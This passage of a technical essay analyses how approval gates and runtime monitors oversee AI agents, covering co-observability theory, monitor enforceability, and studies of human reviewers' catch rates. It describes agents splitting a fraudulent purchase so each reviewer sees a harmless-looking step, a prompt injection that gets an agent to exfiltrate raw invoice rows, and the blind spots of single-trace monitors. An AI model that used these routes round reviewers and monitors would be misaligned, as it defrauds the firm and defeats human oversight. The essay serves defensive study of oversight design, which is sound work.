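The harmless traces $g_i$ can differ between reviewers. Suppose the firm wants no one to pay a new supplier $10,000 or more without the finance director, and the agent sends the five $9,600 payments to five different pairs of reviewers. Each pair sees one payment, which also fits a harmless trace in which the supplier sent a single invoice, so all ten reviewers approve. But no harmless trace contains all five payments, so anyone who saw them together could refuse.

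Suppose the firm wants to prevent payments to companies that don't exist. A real supplier of the same goods could have produced identical forms, so one harmless trace fits all ten views. Someone who read the complete file might find it suspicious, but couldn't refuse payment without also refusing to pay the real supplier. To tell the two apart, somebody needs evidence from outside the file, such as a count of the boxes.

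Real reviewers do sometimes refuse harmless work. Let $r_i$ be the chance that reviewer $i$ refuses $g_i$. Since $h$ looks the same, this is also the chance that they refuse $h$, and

$$\Pr(\text{anyone refuses } h)\le r_1+\dots+r_n.$$

If ten reviewers each refuse 1% of such harmless requests, they stop at most 10% of the harmful ones, whether or not they decide independently. To stop half of the harmful ones, they would have to refuse at least 5% of the harmless ones on average.

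### Co-observability

Control theorists have studied the same problem since the late 1980s, with automatic controllers in place of reviewers. *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) covers systems in which only local controllers can enforce a global rule. Each controller, called a supervisor, observes some events and can disable (prevent) some events. A rule is co-observable if the supervisors between them observe enough to enforce it.

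To put this exactly, let $L$ be the set of event sequences that can happen and $K$ the set that the rule allows, where every beginning of an allowed sequence is also allowed. Let $P_i(s)$ be what supervisor $i$ observes of sequence $s$, and let $C_i$ be the events that supervisor $i$ can disable. Then $K$ is co-observable if, for every $s\in K$ and every next event $\sigma$ that at least one supervisor can disable,

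$$s\sigma\in L\setminus K\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i:\ \sigma\in C_i\ \text{ and }\ \forall s'\in K\,\bigl(P_i(s')=P_i(s)\Rightarrow s'\sigma\notin K\bigr).$$

Whenever the next step would break the rule, someone who can stop that step must have seen enough to rule out every history in which it is allowed. The opening proof left out the power to stop the step. A warehouse worker who knows that nothing arrived but has no say over the receipt or the payment doesn't satisfy the condition.

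Rudie and Willems (1993), in *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, explain that supervisors can enforce exactly the rule $K$ if and only if $K$ is both co-observable and controllable. Controllability means that no event the supervisors are unable to prevent can turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one. If the firm's bank automatically paid every invoice that arrived, the reviewers at step 5 could not stop a payment, whatever they knew.

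A small example, adapted from Ritsuka and Rudie's *A Uniform Approach to Compare Architectures in Decentralized Discrete-Event Systems* (2022), shows how the condition can hold or fail. One reviewer sees only changes to a supplier's bank details, and another sees only invoices. Both must approve the whole sequence before it takes effect.

| What the agent proposes | Bank reviewer sees | Invoice reviewer sees | Strict rule | Looser rule |
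|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the bank details | A change | Nothing | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Pay one invoice | Nothing | One invoice | Allowed | Allowed |
| Change the details, then pay one invoice | A change | One invoice | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Pay two invoices | Nothing | Two invoices | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the strict rule, the bank reviewer refuses every change and the invoice reviewer refuses any second invoice. Together they stop everything forbidden, although neither sees the whole sequence. Under the looser rule, a change or a single invoice is sometimes acceptable on its own, but the combination can still be forbidden. Neither reviewer sees both requests, so neither can object to the combination, and it goes ahead. Dividing the work among reviewers is therefore safe when each forbidden combination looks wrong to at least one of them. An agent that splits a task tries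 to make each part look acceptable to the reviewer who sees it.

### What to do when nobody is sure

The outcome also depends on what happens when reviewers are in doubt. *Do What You Know* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2021) restates this kind of condition in terms of knowledge. A supervisor knows that a step is forbidden if it is forbidden after every sequence that the supervisor can't distinguish from the actual one. In the scheme the paper analyzes, if no supervisor knows enough to decide, all abstain and the step goes ahead.

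Their scheme also includes a conditional refusal, which blocks a step unless someone else positively approves it. A supervisor who is unsure can use this, as long as some colleague will always recognize an allowed step. In the purchasing example, the payment reviewer may not know whether the goods arrived, but knows that the warehouse staff would know. The reviewer could refuse payment unless the warehouse confirms the delivery from its own count. The fictitious supplier would then go unpaid, even though nobody had seen the whole purchase.

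A firm could instead tell reviewers to refuse whenever they are unsure. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, contrast a conjunctive rule, under which a step needs every supervisor's agreement, with a disjunctive rule, under which one supervisor's is enough. The disjunctive rule suits cautious reviewers better, because only one of them has to be certain that a step is allowed. But one corrupt or deceived reviewer could then approve anything, which separation of duty is meant to prevent.

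In principle, a firm could test its approval process for co-observability. Rudie and Willems give a method for two supervisors that builds a machine to track the real sequence in both the system and the rule, along with one look-alike sequence for each supervisor. The process fails the test if the machine can reach a point where the next event breaks the rule but would be allowed after both look-alikes. If the system and the rule each had 20 states, the machine would need about $20^4$ states, or 160,000. With ten supervisors, the same construction would need about $20^{12}$ states, or four quadrillion.

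That growth is probably unavoidable. In *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable*, Yin (2026) notes that the test is PSPACE-hard in the number of supervisors, so researchers don't expect a fast method. Yin also proves that no algorithm can always determine whether suitable supervisors exist when a step may proceed only if exactly one of two supervisors approves it.

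### Putting the pieces in one view

A simpler way to satisfy the condition is to give one party a view of everything and the power to refuse. A monitor, which is software that watches a trace and can block the next action, can do this more cheaply than a person.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested how much it matters whether checking software reads related pieces of information together. They divided protected information among several AI agents, so that one might hold "12" and another "34" from the access code 1234. Another agent combined the pieces and proposed sending the result somewhere the policy prohibited. The researchers changed only what the checking software read, keeping the proposals and the policy the same. Of 480 prohibited actions, 413 went ahead when the software read each piece separately, and none did when it read the pieces together.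 Either way, the system completed 459 of 480 required and permitted actions.

Zhang and colleagues constructed these pieces for the test, so the figures don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. When agents wrote their own messages around the pieces assigned to them, the combining agent recovered prohibited information in 3 of 60 cases, and the wider check stopped all three.

In another test, the information was divided as finely as the team's size allowed. The checker failed to connect the pieces to a particular record in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was available. It lacked usable lineage, which shows what earlier data or items an item was made from. Proposals that the checker couldn't identify went ahead by default.

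### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 what a monitor can enforce by watching one run of a program and halting it before a violation. The monitor can't see the future or what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that any rule enforceable in this way is a safety property, a rule that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, a set $A$ of allowed traces is a safety property if every trace outside $A$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

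$$t\notin A\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall u:\ t[..i]\,u\notin A.$$

Here $t[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of $t$, and $u$ is any continuation. The monitor has to act before the $i$th step.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read one. The rule would stop an agent from reading a confidential file and emailing it to an outsider, which a cumulative limit can't do. A cumulative limit is also a safety property, because the payment that brings the supplier's total to $10,000 violates it and nothing the agent does afterward can undo the violation. Several monitors running together enforce all of their rules.

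Some reasonable rules aren't safety properties. A monitor can't enforce a rule that every genuine supplier eventually gets paid, because an unpaid supplier might still be paid tomorrow. A rule that suppliers must be paid within 30 days is a safety property, because it is broken once the 30 days pass without payment. But a monitor can't enforce every safety property, and Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later corrected and refined the exact boundary of what monitors can enforce in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*.

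In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues added a distinction between actions that a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. If the firm's monitor receives records of company-card purchases only after the shops have charged the card, it can include them in the total but can't stop the purchase that takes the total over the limit. The rule is then uncontrollable in Rudie and Willems's sense.

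A monitor must also run at the right moments. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove in *POLICYGUIDE* that a check triggered only by certain actions is enough only if every possible first departure from the procedure triggers it. They tested customer-service agents on telecom tasks that depend heavily on the order of steps. The agent completed 19% of the tasks correctly in all four attempts with no check, 20% with a check on every account-changing action, and 61% with a verifier that followed the whole workflow. These figures measure correct service rather than resistance to fraud, but a purchasing monitor that ran only at the payment step would similarly not run when an earlier step went wrong.

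### What each additional view reveals

Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, examine which failures a monitor can detect at different levels of access. In these failures, each of an agent's actions passes its own check, but the agent still violates an overall policy covering the user's intent, the purpose of a disclosure, the origin of data, consent and delegated authority. They divide the failures into eight classes and rank monitors by level of access, with each level including everything in the levels below it.

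| Level | What the monitor can now observe | Additional failure it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The current action | None |
| P1 | An estimate of the user's intent | Actions outside the user's task |
| P2 | Data labels and a purpose label | Disclosures that conflict with the purpose label |
| P3 | Where each item came from | Output from a source that the policy rules out |
| P4 | The user's consent for each action | A single disclosure beyond that consent |
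| P5 | Delegated authority and whether anyone has rechecked it | Use of authority that nobody has rechecked |
| P5+ | Running records of intent and consent | Disclosures that together exceed the user's consent |
| P6 | Transfers of data between domains | Labeled data reaching an output, with some false alarms |
| P7 | Other runs for the same purpose | Disclosures that depend on hidden context |

They place six existing safeguards on the ladder. Ordinary human approval is at the bottom because the approver sees only the current action, and it covers none of the eight classes. The two strongest, Fides and SAFEFLOW, reach P6 and cover seven. These placements are based on the published designs, so they are upper limits on what the software might achieve.

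Pandey and colleagues don't place separation of duty on the ladder, but we can infer roughly where each form belongs. Static separation compares a person's permissions with the current action, which is P0. Dynamic and object-based separation also record who has acted, but none of levels P1 to P6 corresponds to a list of names, so these forms would probably detect no more of the eight classes than P0 does. A history rule with a cumulative limit has the kind of running record that appears at P5+, though it may lack most of what the lower levels provide. The ladder has no level for the number of approvers, so a firm that raised the number from two to ten would stay at the same level.

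### Disclosures that depend on hidden context

Unlike the other levels, P7 requires comparing runs. In Pandey and colleagues' example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and allows it to share when the user is free or busy, but not why. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, that busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both runs. Either offer alone would be fine, but the difference between them reveals something about the interview.

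The rule against this concerns pairs of traces $t$ and $t'$:

$$\mathrm{low}(t)=\mathrm{low}(t')\ \wedge\ D(\mathrm{hi}(t))=D(\mathrm{hi}(t'))\ \Rightarrow\ \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t))=\alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t')).$$

Here $\mathrm{low}$ is the declared purpose and other ordinary inputs, and $\mathrm{hi}$ is the sensitive context. The function $D$ selects the part of that context that the assistant may use, in this case the free and busy times. The function $\alpha$ selects the part of the disclosure $\mathrm{obs}$ that matters to the policy. If everything the assistant may use is the same in two runs, what it discloses must also be the same.

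Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees only one trace and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. Any trace agrees with itself, so a single trace always satisfies the rule, and any alarm about it would be false. The reasoning resembles the opening proof, except that the monitor now sees the whole trace. A better model inside the monitor wouldn't help, because an offer of slot 11 also fits an assistant that ignores the interview and always offers slot 11.

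Several remedies remain despite the theorem. A firm can accept false alarms, for instance by blocking every disclosure after the assistant has read confidential information. It can compare runs, while the assistant works or in a later audit. If the assistant's answers vary at random, this comparison gives only statistical evidence, because two offers may differ by chance. The firm can also prevent the problem by having a separate program write the reply from the free and busy times alone.

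This result applies only to disclosures that depend on hidden context. The other seven classes are detectable in a single trace, although one of them only with false alarms. Most split payments are also detectable in a single trace. Whether a supplier's payments exceed a limit depends only on the payments actually made, so a monitor with the right history key can check this without comparing traces. This holds even if the agent handles the five invoices in five separate runs, because the firm can join the runs into one longer trace. P7 concerns a comparison between what the agent did and what it would have done if the hidden information had been different.

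A purchasing rule could still take this form. Suppose the agent may choose freely between two suppliers with equal prices, but must not let a confidential file about a planned takeover influence the choice. Either choice would look normal, and the firm would learn something about the file's influence only by seeing what the agent chose without it.

### Nine judges and a live agent

Pandey and colleagues gave the meeting problem to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked them to judge each action separately. Each model was tested three times on each of ten versions of the scenario. Eight models never blocked a step. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of its 30 trials, but also in 1 of 30 trials where nothing leaked, so this was probably general caution.

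All nine models blocked an obviously improper step, such as forwarding data to an outsider, in all 30 trials. When the researchers showed them both runs together, eight flagged the leak every time and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17 of 30. A stronger model might flag it more often than that when shown both runs, but the theorem implies that it couldn't detect the leak from one run without also flagging harmless runs.

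Another experiment tested a failure that a single-trace monitor can catch. An agent based on Qwen3-30B shared calendar information through tools. Each disclosure passed its own check, but together the disclosures could exceed what the user had consented to. Each row below covers 60 runs.

| Guard | Runs in which the agent exceeded the consent |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Checks each action against the user's purpose | 20 |
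| Adds up disclosures and stops at the limit | 0 |

The cumulative guard blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Since it enforces the same limit that defines the failure, this result mainly confirms that the guard worked as designed. Checking each action more carefully barely helped, which is more informative. A second agent, based on Gemma-4, never exceeded the consent even without a guard, so how often an agent does so depends on the model.

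The researchers also audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the hidden-context leak and found none in 80 trials, which puts the rate below about 4% with 95% confidence. Their first analysis had found a leak, but when they read the raw output, they saw that the agent had offered the same times in both conditions and their software had reacted to a difference in wording. Comparing runs is therefore useful only if someone has carefully defined which differences matter.

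### How much a working monitor catches

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for forbidden combinations that are visible in one trace. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, an approved recipient. The request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

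The monitor records what the agent does and never relies on the agent's own description. When the agent makes a new item $z'$ from items $z_1,\dots,z_k$, the new item inherits all of their lineage:

$$\mathcal{L}(z')\supseteq\mathcal{L}(z_1)\cup\dots\cup\mathcal{L}(z_k).$$

The file report.csv counts as derived from the raw rows, whatever its name. The monitor then compares the proposed action with the user's original restriction and classifies it as allowed, a violation, or unknown if part of the lineage is missing.

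The researchers tested it on 120 points where the next action would violate the policy. It detected 107 (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 95% of violations that were evident from the action itself and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. On 120 matching harmless points, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice.

They also let the monitor block actions while two agents worked, one based on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. In 120 runs containing an attack, the Llama agent carried out unsafe actions in 52 without the monitor and in 6 with it. For the Qwen agent, the number fell from 58 to 7. The monitor also interfered with some legitimate work, reducing the number of harmless tasks completed out of 120 from 104 to 100 for the Llama agent and from 110 to 106 for the Qwen agent.

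To find out what the monitor depended on, the researchers removed parts of it and repeated the tests with the Llama agent:

| Version of the monitor | Violations detected that depended on earlier steps, out of 80 | Attack runs with unsafe actions, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 6 |
| Without lineage links | 48 | 18 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 | 27 |
| Without cumulative state | 16 | 31 |
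| With incomplete activity records | 51 | 8 |

Removing the memory of earlier steps reduced detection the most, as the opening proof suggests, because a violation that depends on those steps then looks much like a harmless request. Incomplete records also reduced detection, but unsafe actions rose only from 6 to 8 because the monitor blocked anything it classified as unknown. This blocking lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks from 83% to 77%.

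Attacks adapted to the monitor reduced detection to 60 of 80. The 120 violating points came from only 24 basic scenarios with five scripted versions of each, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 120 independent scenarios. Both agents used small models, and the main results assume complete and trustworthy records, which a firm with separate payment and card systems might not have.

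Lineage could also help against the fictitious supplier. The receipt form looks the same whether or not the goods exist, but the firm could require every receipt to derive from a record that the warehouse entered. The agent's invented receipt would have no such record in its lineage, so the monitor could block the payment.

This requires tracking lineage more carefully than Hossain and colleagues' monitor does. It treats a new item as something that may derive from everything the agent used to make it. This is cautious when a policy prohibits a source, but risky when a policy requires one. An agent could read an unrelated warehouse record while writing a false receipt, and the receipt would appear to derive from the warehouse.

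Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, found a similar gap in a system that tracks where data came from and how often an agent has used each permission. One of their policies required outgoing text to come from a program that removes private fields. An attacker's text could satisfy the policy by passing through that program, until they added a rule limiting what the program could receive. Their monitor can also require a human to approve an exact action, but it checks only that the approval exists and that nobody has used it before, and assumes the reviewer judged correctly.

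Hossain and colleagues suggest sending a person any case their monitor classifies as unknown, along with a note of what evidence is missing. For the fictitious supplier, the reviewer would read that no warehouse record supports the receipt, and would at least know whom to call.

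## How often human reviewers refuse a harmful request

Even when reviewers know whom to call, approval gates depend on them stopping to make the call at the right moment. In 2026, several research teams measured how often people catch a harmful request or faulty work from an AI agent.

### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these studies. Claude Code is an agent that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows the user a permission prompt and waits for approval before acting. In auto mode, an automated check examines each action instead and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

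Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

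Testers also refused less often as their sessions went on, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have stopped reading after approving dozens of harmless requests, but some of the decline may also reflect which testers reached the later prompts. A tester who approves everything quickly reaches the 50th prompt sooner, and Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous commands at random.

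Figures from ordinary use are consistent with this, though they are harder to interpret. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts, but most commands are presumably harmless, so a perfect reviewer might also reject few. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, though they may simply prefer a different approach rather than have noticed any harm. Still, the gap suggests that people think more carefully about a whole plan than about a single step, and the firm in the purchasing example asks its reviewers only about steps.

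Many users also turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

The 13.6% figure has a sampling error of about two percentage points either way for these testers, but it is a much less certain estimate for a purchasing department. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and an employee whose name goes on a payment might read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the software would have refused in this experiment, which matters because software that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

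Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default in a product it sells, and it says business customers who use the mode submit about 25% more code changes. A low score for people and a high score for the software both support making the mode the default. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

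The test was easy in one respect, because the danger was visible in the text on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, found that approval prompts often leave the danger out. In one of its examples, an agent asks to run an ordinary build command, but the project contains a malicious component that reads the user's login key and changes the computer's settings during the build. The prompt shows only the build command, so even a user who reads all of it won't know about the theft.

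Zhong and colleagues built a file system that records what each command actually changes and holds the changes back until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed pending, so a user could still reject them. This record gives the user better evidence than a command prompt does, but the user still has to act on it.

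### More facts, or the same facts better arranged

Hossain and colleagues measured how much reviewers benefit from better evidence. Their monitor, which tracks where an agent's files came from, also supplies the information for an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. To compare this screen with three others, they recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent working with email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the 12 requests broke the user's instructions.

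| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved, out of 120 | Harmless requests approved, out of 120 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
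| The same facts, arranged in the ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers approved harmful requests almost 31 percentage points less often on the last screen than on the first. Giving them more facts accounted for the first 22.5 points of that drop. The ledger contained no facts that the full log lacked, so the last 8.3 points can come only from how it arranged them.

The ledger shows the user's original restriction verbatim at the top. Below that, it shows the history of the file next to the exact action the agent wants to take, followed by their combined effect. In the invoice case, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending the attachment would transfer it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction. The reviewer can also open the log entries behind each statement.

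The ledger's benefit is uncertain because the difference is only ten approvals, 29 with the ledger and 39 without it, from two different groups of 20 people. Each person judged six harmful requests, so two unusually trusting volunteers in one group could account for most of the difference. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced the approval rate by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval running from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger probably helped, but the data are compatible with no effect or even a slightly harmful one. They had not registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory.

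They give no such interval for the benefit of adding facts, but that difference is nearly three times as large, so it is less likely to be due to chance. General caution explains only a small part of it, because from the first screen to the last, reviewers refused 37 more harmful requests and only seven more harmless ones.

The ledger showed no advantage for the violations most like the purchasing fraud, which depended on a chain across several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Thirty decisions are too few to settle whether the ledger helps in these cases, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to convey such a chain.

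Even with the barest screen, the volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed, so the gap could have several causes. One possible cause is that half of the volunteers' requests were harmful, while each tester saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a "low-prevalence effect" in tasks such as reading mammograms and screening baggage, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Airports counter it by inserting fake threats into the X-ray images. A firm could similarly insert fake purchase requests, which would also let it measure how often its reviewers refuse them.

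### Faster and more confident

A clearer display can also make reviewers more confident in their mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six cases the agent failed to find the youth price and made an estimate instead, and only three participants noticed.

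The second study compared three summaries of work that the agent had finished. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The summaries covered different tasks, so these percentages are not directly comparable. The participants' explanations are more informative, because people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent's process also looks reasonable when it properly completes five forms for a fictitious supplier.

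For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the agent's full log and compared the result with the ordinary display. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) to 77.1% (37 of 48). The published averages imply that both extra correct judgments were about right answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

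Participants who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 before. With only 12 people, all of these estimates are imprecise. The interval for accuracy includes both an improvement and a decline, and the interval for confidence only just excludes no effect.

The check marks may be part of the reason, because the researchers showed one whenever the agent's log recorded a requirement as met, even if the log was wrong. Hossain and colleagues' ledger uses independent records instead of the agent's description. This should make false reassurance less likely, but they have not yet tested how reviewers respond when the ledger is wrong.

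Confidence was also a poor guide to whether code was correct in *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026). Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed its tests, and sometimes passed them despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it.

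In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held beforehand, one person described starting out carefully, then deciding to "let it do it" after seeing the agent do well. Several others said they noticed their own inattention only when something visibly went wrong. When a purchase is split among approvers, they see no sign of a problem until the payment has gone through.

### What another reviewer would add

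If single reviewers miss so much, the natural remedy is to ask more of them. If $n$ people see the same harmful request and each independently refuses it with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of them refuses is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

The second column of the table uses the 13.6% that Anthropic measured, and the third uses the rate late in a session.

| Reviewers | Independent, 13.6% each | Independent, 5% each | 13.6% each on average, with a shared blind spot |
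|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 5.0% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 9.8% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 14.3% | 19.3% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 22.6% | 19.9% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 40.1% | 20.0% |

If reviewers judge independently, five together catch about half of the dangerous commands, and about 15 match the automated check's 89%. If all of them are as tired as the testers were after 50 prompts, ten together catch only 40%.

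The last column shows what can happen when reviewers' judgments are not independent. Suppose one dangerous command in five looks dangerous, with each reviewer having a 68% chance of refusing it, and the other four look harmless to everybody. A single reviewer still catches 13.6% of dangerous commands on average, but even a thousand reviewers could not catch more than 20%.

More generally, let $q$ vary from one request to another, with average $\bar q$. Two reviewers who judge independently once they have a particular request in front of them will catch

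$$1-(1-\bar q)^2-\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

of the harmful requests. The more the requests differ in how easy they are to recognize, the less the second reviewer adds. Differences between reviewers matter less. If the firm picks reviewers at random, the careful and careless ones average out, and the simple formula still holds.

Anthropic's testers refused 137 (14.6%) of the 937 dangerous commands that the software blocked, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 that it let through. If the two had judged independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the software missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, so adding a tester to the automated check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Each tester saw one command, and the published totals don't show whether different testers missed the same ones.

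### Two people checking the same thing

Research on double-checking in other fields gives more direct evidence about pairs of people. Cymek asked 60 participants to search simulated mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise. Only a tenth of the images contained one. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that a partner was inspecting the same images before or after them, but they could not see what the partner had marked.

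People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent inspectors who each found 40% would together have found about 64%. The pairs did better than that because their members happened to do somewhat better individually, finding 50% and 46%. Two independent inspectors with those rates would find 73%, so independence was a good approximation here. Pairs also raised more false alarms than individuals, although both raised few.

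This setting favored independence because the partners were strangers who never communicated, and each of them searched the whole image. In a second experiment, Cymek showed the second inspectors marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were reliable until the last quarter of the images, where this partner missed every target. The second inspectors spent about seven seconds on each image, compared with nine for the first inspectors, but they still found roughly as many of the targets this partner missed as people working alone did. Pairs again did much better than individuals.

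Reviewers did worse in other experiments. Cymek describes a study in which people checked documents for errors. The second checker spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already checked the document, but not when the first checker was less reliable. The reviewers who release the payment in the purchasing example are in a similar position, since they can see that eight colleagues have approved everything so far.

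In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person. Psychologists call this reduced effort on a shared task social loafing. It disappeared when participants expected feedback on their individual performance, and pairs then did better than individuals. A firm that wants two real checks should therefore probably tell its reviewers that it will examine each person's decisions separately.

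Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviews 13 studies of the practice and finds insufficient evidence that it leads to fewer errors than a single check. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors, one found no association, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

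A record of a double-check does not show what the second nurse did. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* explains that some second nurses verify everything independently, while others confirm what a colleague has just told them. The chart may look the same either way. The firm's approval log, which lists two names at each step, has the same limitation.

Double-checks can fail badly under pressure. In simulated emergencies, *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* found 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it anyway, so a second look at that step might have helped. In the other 15, they apparently checked other parts of the task but not the step that was wrong.

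Engineers who estimate human reliability allow for this kind of dependence. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes an established technique that adjusts the chance that a person fails according to what happened in the previous step, using five levels of dependence from zero to complete. As a rough illustration, suppose that the second reviewer copies the first one's decision half the time and judges independently otherwise. Two reviewers who each catch 13.6% of harmful requests would then catch 19.5% together, instead of the 25.4% they would catch if they always judged independently.

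### When each reviewer sees a different part

All of these calculations assume that every reviewer sees the harmful thing. In Cymek's experiments, both partners searched the same image, so the second could find a target that the first had missed. If each had received only half of the image, the partner whose half didn't contain the target could not have found it, however carefully they looked.

Splitting a task has the same effect on an approval process. Suppose that only the receipt in the purchasing example contains anything suspicious, and that each of its two reviewers has a 13.6% chance of noticing. The other eight approvals are for forms with nothing wrong in them. Ignoring refusals for unrelated reasons, the chance of stopping the purchase is then at most 25.4%. A firm that applied the formula to all ten reviewers would expect 76.8%.

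A more careful agent leaves nothing suspicious in any of the forms, so the reviewers refuse only as often as they refuse harmless requests. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. If the reviewers refused at that rate, ten of them acting independently would stop the fictitious purchase about 26% of the time, and would stop a purchase from a genuine new supplier just as often.

These percentages are not reliable predictions, because none of the studies divided one harmful task among several reviewers. Anthropic's testers, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, and the participants in the two studies of finished work each judged requests alone. The pairs in the double-checking research shared a task, but both members of each pair were supposed to check the same images, machines or medicines.

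An experiment on splitting would have to give some groups the complete purchase and other groups one step per person, with the same fraud and number of reviewers. It would also need matching purchases from genuine suppliers, because otherwise a group that refused everything would look safest. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but a realistic test would make the harmful ones much rarer. That would require many more participants, since most decisions would be about purchases that nobody should refuse.

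## How reviewers are chosen and how much of the task each one sees

If a firm picks reviewers at random, as Clark and Wilson suggested, a planned conspiracy is "only safe by chance", in Simon and Zurko's words. In the purchasing example, suppose two of the ten reviewers agree to help with the fraud. An agent that chooses its own reviewers can send all five steps to those two. If the gate draws a new pair for each step instead, it has 45 possible pairs, and the chance that it draws the two conspirators every time is

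$$\left(\frac{1}{45}\right)^{5}\approx\frac{1}{185\text{ million}}.$$

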